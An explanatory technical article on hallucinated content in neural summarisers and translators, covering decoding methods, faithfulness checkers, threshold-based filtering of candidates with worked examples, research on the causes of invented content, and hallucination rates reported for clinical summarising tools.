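# Hallucinated content in neural text generators and the use of faithfulness thresholds to prune candidate outputs

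## Hallucinated content, faithfulness scores and thresholds

A neural text generator is a program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities computed by a trained neural network. Many generators work from an input, called the source, such as a news article to summarise, a sentence to translate or rephrase, or a table of figures to put into prose. Hallucinated content is any part of the output that the source does not support, such as a wrong date, an invented cause or a name that is not in the article. It usually reads as smoothly as the rest, which makes it hard to spot by reading.

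One common remedy for hallucination is to filter a generator's outputs without changing the generator. The filter collects several outputs for the same source (the candidates), uses an automatic checker to score how well the source supports each one, and discards those that score below a cut-off, the faithfulness threshold. This works with almost any generator. However, the easiest way for a candidate to score well is to repeat the source, so a strict filter tends to leave near-copies. How much accuracy the filter adds, and how much variety it removes, depends on how the candidates are produced, what the checker measures and where the threshold is set.

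### How a generator produces candidates

A sequence-to-sequence generator turns one string of text into another. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If x is the source and y is an output of n tokens, the probability of the output is a product:

P(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Each factor in the product is the probability of the next token given the source and the tokens produced so far. Training raises the probability the network assigns to the references, the human-written outputs paired with the sources in its training set. No factor measures whether the source supports the output, so fluent but invented text can be highly probable.

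The decoding method is the rule that turns these probabilities into text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ outputs of twenty tokens, which is too many to check, so practical methods consider only a small fraction of them.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back, so it can miss more probable outputs. Suppose the next word is "close" with probability 0.6 or "shut" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "close" and 0.9 after "shut". Greedy decoding picks "close" and ends with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while picking "shut" would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the k most probable partial outputs at every step. With k = 2, it keeps both words and finds the more probable output. It also finishes with k complete outputs, which can serve as a pool of candidates.

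Nucleus sampling, defined in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, after rescaling those probabilities to sum to one. If four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and p is 0.9, the set holds the top three, with rescaled probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The set shrinks to a token or two when one continuation is much more probable than the rest, and grows when many are plausible. This removes the tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together would be drawn often enough to ruin a text. Running the sampler N times gives N candidates.

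Holtzman and colleagues were concerned with open-ended writing, where beam search with the GPT-2 model fell into repetitive loops. They noted that summarisation and translation suffer less from this, because the source restricts what can come next. In those tasks, the randomness of sampling makes the output less factually accurate. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports human ratings of summaries of 200 articles from each of two news collections, and nucleus sampling did worst on both. On XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, raters found no factual error in 45.0% of greedy summaries, 43.5% of beam search summaries and 32.0% of nucleus summaries. On CNN/DM, whose summaries run to several sentences, the figures were 92.5%, 98.0% and 81.5%.

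The choice of decoding method therefore partly determines the trade-off between accuracy and variety. Beam search produces comparatively faithful candidates that often differ by only a word or two, while sampling produces more varied candidates with more hallucinated content. Selection can still help with either method. When Wan and colleagues widened the beam, the best faithfulness score in the pool kept rising, while the score of the most probable candidate hardly changed. The pool contained better summaries that the generator's own probabilities did not rank first.

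### Faithfulness and factuality

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions for summaries. A summary is hallucinated if it contains at least one span of words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that nobody could infer from it. One of the paper's sources is a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary contained the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentions Khan as a likely rival, not as a former mayor. Another system called the candidate "Nigel" Goldsmith, which is an extrinsic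 hallucination because the name has no basis in the article.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports an output, and factuality is whether the output is true of the world. A third system, summarizing the same article, placed the election in 2016, a year the article does not give. That year is correct, so the detail is true but unsupported. The journalist's own summary also included it. A checker that has only the article cannot tell this correct year from an incorrect one, so a strict faithfulness filter will reject both. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in the article.

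Whether to reject true additions depends on how the summary will be used. Maynez and colleagues would accept them when they improve the summary, but say that the field has no consensus. A little background knowledge is welcome in a sports report, but probably not in a summary of a contract or a drug trial.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word "hallucination" from early neural machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source, through summarisation, to its present loose sense of anything fluent and false. They propose that anyone using the term should name the "world" against which claims count as true or false, which in summarisation is the source document. Otherwise, a report that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40% could mean several things.

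The term "extrinsic" is especially easy to misread. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines it as inconsistency with the model's training data, and widens "intrinsic" to include content that the input neither supports nor contradicts. An invented ticket price in a summary is extrinsic by the 2020 definition but could be intrinsic by the *HalluLens* definition. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties "extrinsic" to training data. The older sense is more practical for filtering, because a filter has the source but usually has no access to the generator's training data.

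### Kinds of faithfulness score

A faithfulness score is an automatic checker's estimate of how well the source supports a candidate. Most checkers compute it in one of three ways.

The entailment classifier is the oldest type of faithfulness checker still in wide use. One text entails another if the second follows from the first. The classifier takes the source as premise and the candidate as hypothesis, and outputs probabilities that the source entails the candidate, contradicts it or leaves it open. Checkers usually score each sentence separately. *Faithful by Design* (2026), an evaluation of clinical trial summaries, scores each summary by the share of its sentences whose entailment probability exceeds 0.5. *PrefixNLI* (2025) also uses the share of supported sentences. Under this kind of scoring, a four-sentence summary with one invented sentence gets 0.75 and passes a threshold of 0.7.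 Anyone who wants no invented content has to require that every sentence pass.

Long sources cause another difficulty because a classifier that cannot take in the whole document splits it into chunks, scores the sentence against each and keeps the highest score. If a sentence draws on two distant passages, there may be no single chunk that fully supports it. Godbole and Jia (2025) found this problem in *Verify with Caution* when they made one checker work in chunks of 500 tokens. The checker switched to "unsupported" far more often when the split broke up the wording that a claim shared with its document.

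To compute a question-answering score, one model writes questions from the candidate, together with the answers the candidate gives, and another model answers the same questions from the source. The candidate gets credit when the answers match. In the test by Maynez and colleagues, the score's rank correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was only 0.04, against 0.43 for entailment. Errors accumulate across these steps, and a question can itself contain the invented detail. One system wrote of a collapsed coal mine, the question generator asked what type of mine had collapsed, and the answering model found "coal" in the article, so the hallucinated summary earned credit. Later versions of the method are better.

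The newest method is to prompt a large language model to judge faithfulness. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) gives the model the document, one sentence of the summary and a list of error types, and asks for a verdict with an explanation. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, ask for a single verdict on the whole response, which fails if even one claim lacks support. They average the results from two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to favour their own outputs. On 320 responses that people had also rated, GPT-5 caught about two thirds of the ungrounded responses and wrongly failed about a quarter of the grounded ones. Gemini caught about half and wrongly failed a sixth.

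The evidence conflicts on which kind of checker is best. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared all three kinds on English summaries from six domains, and a language model judge agreed best with people in four of them. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested short hotel descriptions and found that entailment scores tracked human ratings moderately well, while language model judges were unreliable. The human labels used to validate the judges came from crowdworkers and were of poor quality, so that result deserves somewhat less weight. Still, a checker that works on news may not work on hotel descriptions.

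Cost matters too, because every candidate must be checked. *MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a classifier with 770 million parameters, trained on artificial errors that GPT-4 had helped to construct, could match GPT-4 as a checker at one four-hundredth of the cost. It also introduced LLM-AggreFact, now the usual benchmark, which pools eleven collections of claims with human labels. The benchmark ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. In January 2025 Godbole and Jia reported 77.4% for a leading checker. By November 2026 the best systems scored about 79.5%, a gain of about two points. One of them was presented in *GauntletScore* by Hobbs and Hinson (2026), whose company sells it.

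Selecting candidates on any of these scores alone favors copied and vague text, because both score high on faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues observe that the first sentence of any document will always pass an entailment check against that document. Cheng and colleagues found answers so vague that nothing in them could be wrong, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", and added a separate test of whether the response addresses the request at all.

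### Two things called diversity

The word "diversity" covers two different quantities in this literature, and it is worth keeping them apart.

One is the difference among candidates. Its usual measure is Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed for spotting generators that keep producing the same few texts. BLEU measures how many short word sequences one text shares with others. Self-BLEU computes it for each candidate against all the rest and takes the average:

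Self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(yᵢ, all candidates except yᵢ)

A lower score means more diverse text. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of texts, which hardly matters for ten candidates. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites reports that the measure can miss the collapse it is meant to detect. It also compares only wording, so two sentences that say the same thing in different words count as diverse.

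The other quantity is distance from the source, or abstractiveness. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the source into the candidate, usually divided by length. A rougher measure is the share of the candidate's word pairs that also occur in the source. For example, if the source is "The museum will close on Monday for roof repairs and reopen in June," the candidate "Roof work will shut the museum from Monday until June" has nine word pairs, of which only "the museum" occurs in the source.

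Outputs can differ from the source without differing from each other, and vice versa. Five copies of the same heavily reworded text are all far from the source but identical to each other. Five summaries that each copy a different sentence from a long article differ greatly from each other but contain no new wording. A filter may reduce one kind of difference and not the other, and a single "diversity" figure measures only one of them.

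### Threshold, reranking and weighted sum

The museum sentence is enough to show how selection behaves. The table lists six candidates, each with a faithfulness score and a distance from the source between 0 and 1. The scores were set by hand for illustration, not computed by a checker.

| Candidate | Faithfulness score | Distance from source |
|---|---|---|
| The museum will close on Monday for roof repairs and will reopen in June. | 0.98 | 0.10 |
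| The museum closes Monday for repairs to its roof and opens again in June. | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Roof work will shut the museum from Monday until June. | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| A leaking roof will shut the museum from Monday until June. | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| The museum shuts on Monday for a £2 million roof repair and reopens in June. | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Storm damage has forced the gallery to shut its doors until summer. | 0.08 | 0.95 |

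The source supports the top three. The others add a leak, a price and a storm. A threshold discards everything that scores below it:

| Threshold | Survivors | Survivors with an invention | Mean distance of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Up to a threshold of 0.9, the fall in average distance from the source is mostly acceptable, because it comes from removing invented words, which are absent from the source. Beyond 0.9 there are no errors left to remove, and raising the threshold to 0.97 discards two correct rewrites and keeps only the near-copy. Any threshold from just above 0.62 up to 0.93 would have kept the same three candidates, but in practice nobody knows where such a gap lies or whether there is one. Godbole and Jia used a threshold of 0.5 by convention and found that the best setting depends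 on the purpose. Tuning the threshold to estimate how often systems hallucinate improved those estimates, while tuning it for balanced accuracy made them worse. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that gives a statistical guarantee.

Reranking uses no cut-off. It sorts the candidates by faithfulness score instead of the generator's own probability and returns the top one. With N sampled candidates, this is best-of-N selection. It always returns a candidate, however low the scores, which is convenient but also a weakness. If the pool held only the leak, the price and the storm, reranking would return the leak, whereas a threshold of 0.9 would return nothing and the system would have to sample again or decline. From the full pool, reranking picks the near-copy at 0.98, although the source supports two fresher sentences just as well.

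A weighted sum puts the variety into the score itself:

total = α × faithfulness + (1 − α) × distance

Wan and colleagues used a sum of this form with α = 0.75, although they used it to guide the choice of tokens while the summary was being generated. On the museum candidates, that weight gives 0.84 to the "roof work" sentence and 0.76 to the near-copy. The "roof work" sentence, which is the good rewrite, ranks first for any α between about 0.33 and 0.87. At α = 0.3, however, the storm sentence ranks first, with 0.69 against 0.66, because a sum lets enough novelty make up for any amount of invention. A threshold prevents this, and the two combine well. Discarding candidates with faithfulness below 0.9 before taking the most distant one left rules out the storm sentence, whatever the weight. The same sum works for the other sense of diversity if its second term measures how much a candidate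 differs from those already selected.

### When the checker makes mistakes

In the museum example, every supported candidate scored above every unsupported one. Real checkers don't separate the two so cleanly, so a filter's results depend on three numbers: the share b of candidates that are faithful before filtering, the share t of faithful candidates that pass, and the share u of unfaithful candidates that pass.

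Faithful share of survivors = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × u)

Suppose 27% of candidates are faithful, which is about what Maynez and colleagues found for the best system in their study, and a checker passes 80% of the faithful candidates and 20% of the unfaithful ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 270 are faithful and 216 of those pass, while 730 are unfaithful and 146 of those pass. About 60% of the 362 candidates that pass are therefore faithful. The filter has more than doubled the share of faithful candidates, but about 40% of those it passes still contain hallucinated content.

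Passing the checker multiplies the odds that a candidate is faithful by t/u, which is 4 here. The starting odds are 27 to 73, so the odds after passing are still only about 3 to 2. For 95% of the survivors to be faithful, the multiplier would have to be about 51. A checker that still passed 80% of faithful candidates could then pass no more than 1.6% of unfaithful ones.

An 80/20 checker is about as good as any now available. Hobbs and Hinson's system passes 81.9% of supported claims and rejects 77.2% of unsupported ones, averaged over the benchmark's eleven collections. At those rates, the formula implies that 57% of survivors are faithful. One of the commercial models inside their system, used alone, passes 89.1% and rejects 66.6%. Its balanced accuracy is less than two points lower, yet just under half of its survivors would be faithful. When many candidates are unfaithful, the rate of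 rejecting unsupported claims therefore matters much more than balanced accuracy suggests. These rates are for single claims, most of them one sentence long. If errors were independent, a candidate with three supported sentences would pass all three checks only 55% of the time, so a strict filter penalizes longer outputs regardless of their quality.

Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 summarisation leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases. If a better generator produces candidates that are 90% faithful, the same 80/20 checker raises that share to 97% among the survivors. Out of every 1,000 candidates, it removes 80 unfaithful ones and 180 faithful ones.

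The checker's mistakes are not random, although the formula treats them as if they were. Godbole and Jia compared two checkers with nearly equal balanced accuracy. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one checker were rejected by both. Both checkers also tended to reject faithful claims that paraphrased heavily and to pass unfaithful claims that copied most of their wording from the source. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest word overlap. They can miss sentences like "The museum will close on Monday for roof repairs and reopen in July."

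This bias reduces variety even at a moderate threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the faithful candidates are near-copies and half are free rewrites, and that the checker passes 95% of the near-copies and 65% of the rewrites. Its overall pass rate for faithful candidates is still 80%, so the calculation above doesn't change. But near-copies make up 59% of the faithful candidates that pass, up from 50% before filtering.

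## The XSum study of 2020 and the causes of invented content

The figure of 27% faithful candidates in the last calculation comes from a 2020 study in which Maynez and colleagues had people check summaries from four systems. Those systems are long obsolete, but the study still matters because later researchers used its annotations to test explanations of why generators invent content.

### How the study counted

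Maynez and colleagues randomly selected 500 articles from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each. One was the reference, an introductory sentence by the journalist who wrote the article. The other four came from systems trained on XSum's 204,045 training pairs. PtGen is a recurrent network that can copy words from the source. TConvS2S is a convolutional network that also takes in the article's topics. TranS2S and BertS2S are both Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The main difference between them is that TranS2S started with random weights, while BertS2S started with the weights of BERT, a network already trained on a large body of general text.

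Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked every unsupported span and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated system summaries were nevertheless true. A summary counted as true only if all three agreed.

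| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| References | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

About three quarters of the system summaries contained unsupported content, as did about three quarters of the journalists' own. BertS2S had the lowest rate of the systems, at 73.1%. Only 7.8 percentage points of that came from summaries whose additions were true, so about 89% of its hallucinated summaries failed the truth check (Maynez and colleagues put it at over 90%). For PtGen the share was above 96%.

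Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. That presumption is reasonable. The main difference between the journalists and the systems is that a journalist who adds the year of an election knows the year, while the systems learned to add such details without a reliable way of getting them right.

These rates reflect XSum more than summarisation in general. Maynez and colleagues chose the collection because a system cannot do well on it by copying sentences, and they reasoned that longer summaries would be even harder. Wan and colleagues later collected ratings that suggest the opposite, since beam search made far fewer errors on CNN/DM, where summaries are longer but stay closer to the article's wording.

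### References that contain unsupported content

The most obvious suspect is the training data. A network that learns from references full of unsupported details should learn to produce unsupported details, and the arithmetic of training shows how. The usual measure of error is the log loss, −log P(y|x), which grows as the network gives a reference less probability and becomes infinite at zero. Suppose that 35% of the headlines for a certain kind of article include a weekday that the article does not mention. If the network adds a weekday with probability q, its average loss on that choice is

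−0.35 × log q − 0.65 × log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 0.35. A perfectly trained network therefore puts a weekday into about a third of the headlines it samples, and has to guess which day.

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) examines 300 titles from Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, and finds that 35% contain facts missing from the accompanying text. In one example, the text announced a new Microsoft operating system, and the title added that the upgrade would reach businesses on Thursday. Titles with new facts had an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, and more than 80% of titles with a loss above 40 required some invention. The loss is therefore a rough detector of bad references, and using it requires no extra computation.

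Loss truncation uses each example's loss to decide whether to skip it during training. The network first trains on everything, because early losses are uninformative and the network can learn grammar even from a bad reference. After that, the procedure keeps a running estimate of the distribution of losses and skips the examples with the highest losses, which make up a fraction c of the data. On Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6, so they skipped more than half of the data. They then sampled many headlines per article and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. The average rating was 3.79 for these headlines, 3.63 for the human references and 3.51 for beam search with an ordinary network.

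The result is encouraging, but it combines the effects of two changes. There are no accuracy ratings for the truncated network without the selection step, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from skipping bad references. The selection step also reduced diversity. On a statistical measure of diversity, plain sampling from the truncated network scored 0.88, while the selected headlines scored 0.12.

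The theory behind the method does not help much at this setting either. It bounds the total variation distance between the network's outputs and human ones, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how easily an ideal classifier could tell them apart:

(distance)² ≤ ½ × KL + 2c + c²

KL is the divergence between the network and the references that remain after truncation. With c = 0.6, the last two terms alone add up to 1.56. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound then holds for any network.

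In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) tested the same explanation without discarding any training data. She used WikiBio, which pairs the fact table of a Wikipedia biography with a sentence about the person. Earlier researchers had found that 62% of these sentences, which serve as references, contained information missing from the table. Filippova gave every training pair a noise score, sorted the pairs into five levels and put a tag for the level in front of each input. The network thus learned what references at each level look like. At test time, she always supplied the tag for the cleanest level.

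She computed the noise score in two ways. The simple version is the share of the reference's words that do not occur in the table. The other compares two networks with the same design, only one of which receives the table as input. A word counts as noise if the network with the table predicts a different word and gives the actual word less probability than the network without the table. Say the table lists a person's profession as writer and gives no nationality, while the reference calls the person "a french writer". The network with the table predicts "writer" right after "a". The other network assigns a little probability to any nationality, so it gives "french" a higher probability than the first network does, and the word counts as noise.

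Raters who checked outputs for 200 tables judged 51% of the ordinary network's sentences fully faithful, compared with 76% with word-overlap tags and 66% with tags from the two-network comparison. The two-network tags lost no information, since sentences still covered 4.5 table cells on average, as they did with the ordinary network. Word-overlap tags lowered the average to 4.3. In one of Filippova's examples, the same network adds more unsupported detail about the same person when it is given tags for less faithful text. This is good evidence that inventing content is partly a style the network learns.

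Filippova also tried training on only the cleanest fifth of the data. This barely raised an automatic estimate of precision, from 75.9 to 76.3, and lowered recall from 42.0 to 37.7. Noisy references evidently contain a lot that is useful for training, which may also be why loss truncation starts by training on all the data.

However, noisy references cannot fully explain the hallucinations. If the XSum systems had only been imitating journalists, they would have misrepresented the article about as often as journalists did, in 7.4% of summaries, but they did so in 16.9% to 19.9%. Some of the journalists' misrepresentations were also harmless. For example, a journalist who knows who holds the office may write "President Obama" when the article never connects the name to the office. TranS2S and BertS2S also learned from the same references, yet BertS2S hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries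 and TranS2S in 79.3%.

PtGen, which can copy words from the source text, had the fewest summaries with extrinsic hallucinations and the most with intrinsic ones. Copying gets the right names into a summary, but it does not ensure that the relations between them are correct.

### What likelihood training leaves out

The generator's training does not measure whether the source supports the output, and it would not do so even if the references were flawless. Suppose a network writing about the museum's closure gives "June" a probability of 0.6 and "July" 0.4 as the month of reopening, and the reference has "June". The loss on that word is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The loss is the same if the network gives "close" 0.6 and "shut" 0.4 and the reference has "close". Training therefore pushes equally hard against "July" and "shut", although "July" would be false and "shut" would be correct.

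The XSum annotations partly support this. ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap between a summary and its reference, had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness. Likelihood training roughly optimizes for closeness to the reference, but that closeness was a poor guide to whether the source document supported the summary. Choosing among the four systems' summaries by entailment raised the share of faithful summaries by almost five percentage points.

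Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize this observation mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their best-known result concerns facts that a model has to recall, so parts of their analysis may not apply when the model is given the source.

They start from a context c, which can include an article and an instruction, and a set of plausible responses to it. Some responses are valid and the rest are errors. They then imagine a classification test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid responses from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. The generator takes the test by classing a response as valid whenever its own probability for that response exceeds a fixed cut-off. If the generator misclassifies a share m of the items, then its rate of generating errors satisfies

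error rate ≥ 2m − (most valid responses for any context) / (fewest errors for any context) − δ

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the generator's own outputs clear the cut-off and how often training examples do. With m = 0.10, a ratio of 0.01 and δ = 0.02, at least 17% of outputs contain errors. The proof assumes error-free training data, so clean references alone would not prevent errors.

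This theorem holds when the model has a source, since the source is part of the context. But the error rate it guarantees may be small, because a capable model with the article can rule out most wrong responses, which makes m small.

The better-known result is about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only its first stage of training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, dealt only with such facts. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version covers text generated without a prompt and defines a fact as a statement that the training distribution can produce. That leaves no place for a source document. The birthday result matters for summaries only where the output adds something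 from outside the source, as XSum's references often do.

The "poor models" part of Kalai and colleagues' analysis best fits intrinsic hallucination. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same words with "He". The context determines the right endings, "her mind" and "his mind", but the model predicts from only "out of" in both cases. If it continues with "her" with probability q, it is wrong at least 1 − q of the time in the first case and at least q in the second, so its average error is at least one half. No amount of clean data would fix this. A modern counterpart is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted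 correctly.

Their other main argument is that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed graded this way. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%. The argument also applies to tasks with a source, because a summariser gains nothing by leaving out a doubtful date if the grader only counts correct details. This is an extrapolation, however, since none of the ten benchmarks is mainly a summarisation test.

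The term δ also matters for filtering, because a generator can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. One that always repeats a sentence from its source, or always declines to answer, makes no errors. A strict faithfulness filter has a milder version of this effect. It lowers the error rate by moving the outputs away from the distribution that the generator learned, which removes some of their variety. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds a similar tension. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

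### Uncertain steps and random draws

None of this explains why a network invents at one word and not at another. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suspected that it happens when the network is unsure how to continue and falls back on words that were common in training. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one next token takes most of the probability and high when many tokens share it:

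H = −Σ p(y | earlier tokens, source) × log p(y | earlier tokens, source)

They ran two summarisation networks over the 500 XSum references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated and recorded the entropy at every token. In one network, entropy averaged 2.39 at supported tokens and 3.11 at the first token of a hallucinated span. In the other, it rose from 3.81 to 4.20. (The paper's text and its appendix disagree about which network is which.) After the first token, entropy dropped back to about its normal level, which makes sense because an invented first name, for example, may make the surname easy to predict.

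The correction they tried compares two probabilities for each possible next token, one from the summariser and one from a language model that never sees the source. The difference of their logarithms is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log p(y | earlier tokens, source) − log p(y | earlier tokens)

A token scores well if the source makes it more likely than it would otherwise be. Using PMI throughout damaged the summaries, so van der Poel and colleagues applied it only at uncertain steps, where entropy reaches a threshold τ, and gave the second term a weight λ:

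score = log p(y | earlier tokens, source) − λ × log p(y | earlier tokens), if H ≥ τ

In an example with invented probabilities, a summary begins "The museum will reopen in", and the source mentions June but not spring. The summariser gives "spring" a probability of 0.20 and "June" 0.15, so it would choose "spring". The language model, which does not see the source, gives them 0.25 and 0.02. The adjusted score subtracts λ times the language model's log probability from the summariser's. At λ = 0.13, close to the value used for one of the two networks, "June" scores −1.39 and "spring" −1.43, so the summariser chooses "June".

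The link between uncertainty and invented content is better supported than the correction, whose measured gains were small. One automatic factuality score rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the weaker network and from 0.126 to 0.128 for the stronger one, while a second score fell for both. Van der Poel and colleagues reasonably trust the first score more because its checker was trained on XSum, but they had no human ratings to check either score against. They also chose λ and τ on the same 500 summaries they used to show that hallucinated tokens lost probability. In one of their examples, about a driver who had killed a man on a motorbike, the correction produced a summary in which a couple had died.

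Later versions of mutual-information decoding did better. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) suspected that an article's topic triggers stock phrases, so they compared each token's probability with its probability in that topic area rather than in text generally. They reported more faithful summaries on XSum.

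Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, brought the method to large language models. At each token, their system runs the same model on the full source, on a selection of key sentences and on the instruction alone. It then combines the raw scores s, which the model would normally convert into probabilities:

score = (1 + a) × [b × s(full source) + c × s(key sentences)] − a × s(no source)

Here b + c = 1, and a small added network chooses all three weights at every token. On CNN/DM articles, GPT-Neo, a model from 2021, scored 70.5 on an automatic consistency measure with ordinary decoding, 83.6 with a fixed-weight comparison and 85.2 with SARA. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues removed only the comparison with the no-source scores, the result fell to 70.6, so nearly all the benefit came from subtracting what the model would have written without the article. The small network trained partly on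 the consistency score, which would normally be a concern, but a version trained without it still reached 84.6.

This is strong evidence that, at least in GPT-Neo, patterns learned in training were overriding the source. Llama 2, a better model, gained much less, going from 91.3 to 94.0. Either stronger models rely less on such patterns, or the scores were already too high for the checker to show much improvement.

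Random sampling is the last suspected cause. It cannot explain the XSum rates, because all four systems used beam search, but it adds further errors by occasionally picking tokens to which the network assigns a low probability. If each of 20 tokens has a 1% chance of such an error, about 18% of outputs contain at least one, while greedy decoding would produce none of these errors. Kang and Hashimoto's raters also gave the same ordinary network a lower accuracy score with unrestricted sampling (2.96) than with beam search (3.51).

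### Rates in 2026

Current generators do much better than the systems of 2020, according to the leaderboard that Hobbs and Hinson cite, although few measurements are directly comparable. Much of the other recent evidence comes from hospitals, where the source is a patient's record and mistakes can have serious consequences.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the largest of the hospital counts, from a 2026 medRxiv preprint by Bodanki and colleagues. They evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summarising tool built into the records software of a seven-hospital system. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated.

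The 11.79% is a rate per claim, while the XSum figures are rates per summary. At about 60 claims a summary, it works out to an average of roughly seven flagged claims in each. Most of these summaries would probably count as hallucinated by the XSum standard, which requires only one unsupported span. The rate also depends on the detector's accuracy. The detector's labels matched physicians' judgments on 96.95% of claims, but that test covered only five summaries and 295 claims, so the 11.79% is less precise than it looks.

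The tool drew on an average of just 5.8% of each patient's notes. Limited input space may be one reason. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that an earlier Epic tool, which ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, summarised only a selection of notes because it had room for 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. It is unclear from the reported figures whether reading so little also makes a tool invent more. A claim can be absent from the notes that the tool read but supported elsewhere in the record, which complicates the idea of a source. When the Epic IP Insights tool summarised the same case twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

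Other clinical studies report lower rates. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinated, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Omissions were more than twice as common, at 3.45%. Faithfulness scores do not measure omissions, which matters when a filter rewards short, safe text.

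*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses to clinicians' notes, or 3.4%. This figure does not measure faithfulness alone, because the system was giving advice and the definition of hallucination included anything clinically inaccurate. Some errors were misreadings of the source, such as interpreting "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The evaluators also classified eight cases as contradictions of the note. In their example, the response stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, but the note did not mention hydration. This is an extrinsic hallucination under the 2020 definitions.

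People make mistakes in these documents too, so the relevant comparison is often with a doctor's own draft. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in which an AI tool drafted summaries of 100 hospital stays. Residents changed less in the AI drafts than in physician-written ones, even though senior physicians found more errors in the AI drafts. The residents seem to have checked the fluent AI text less carefully than it needed.

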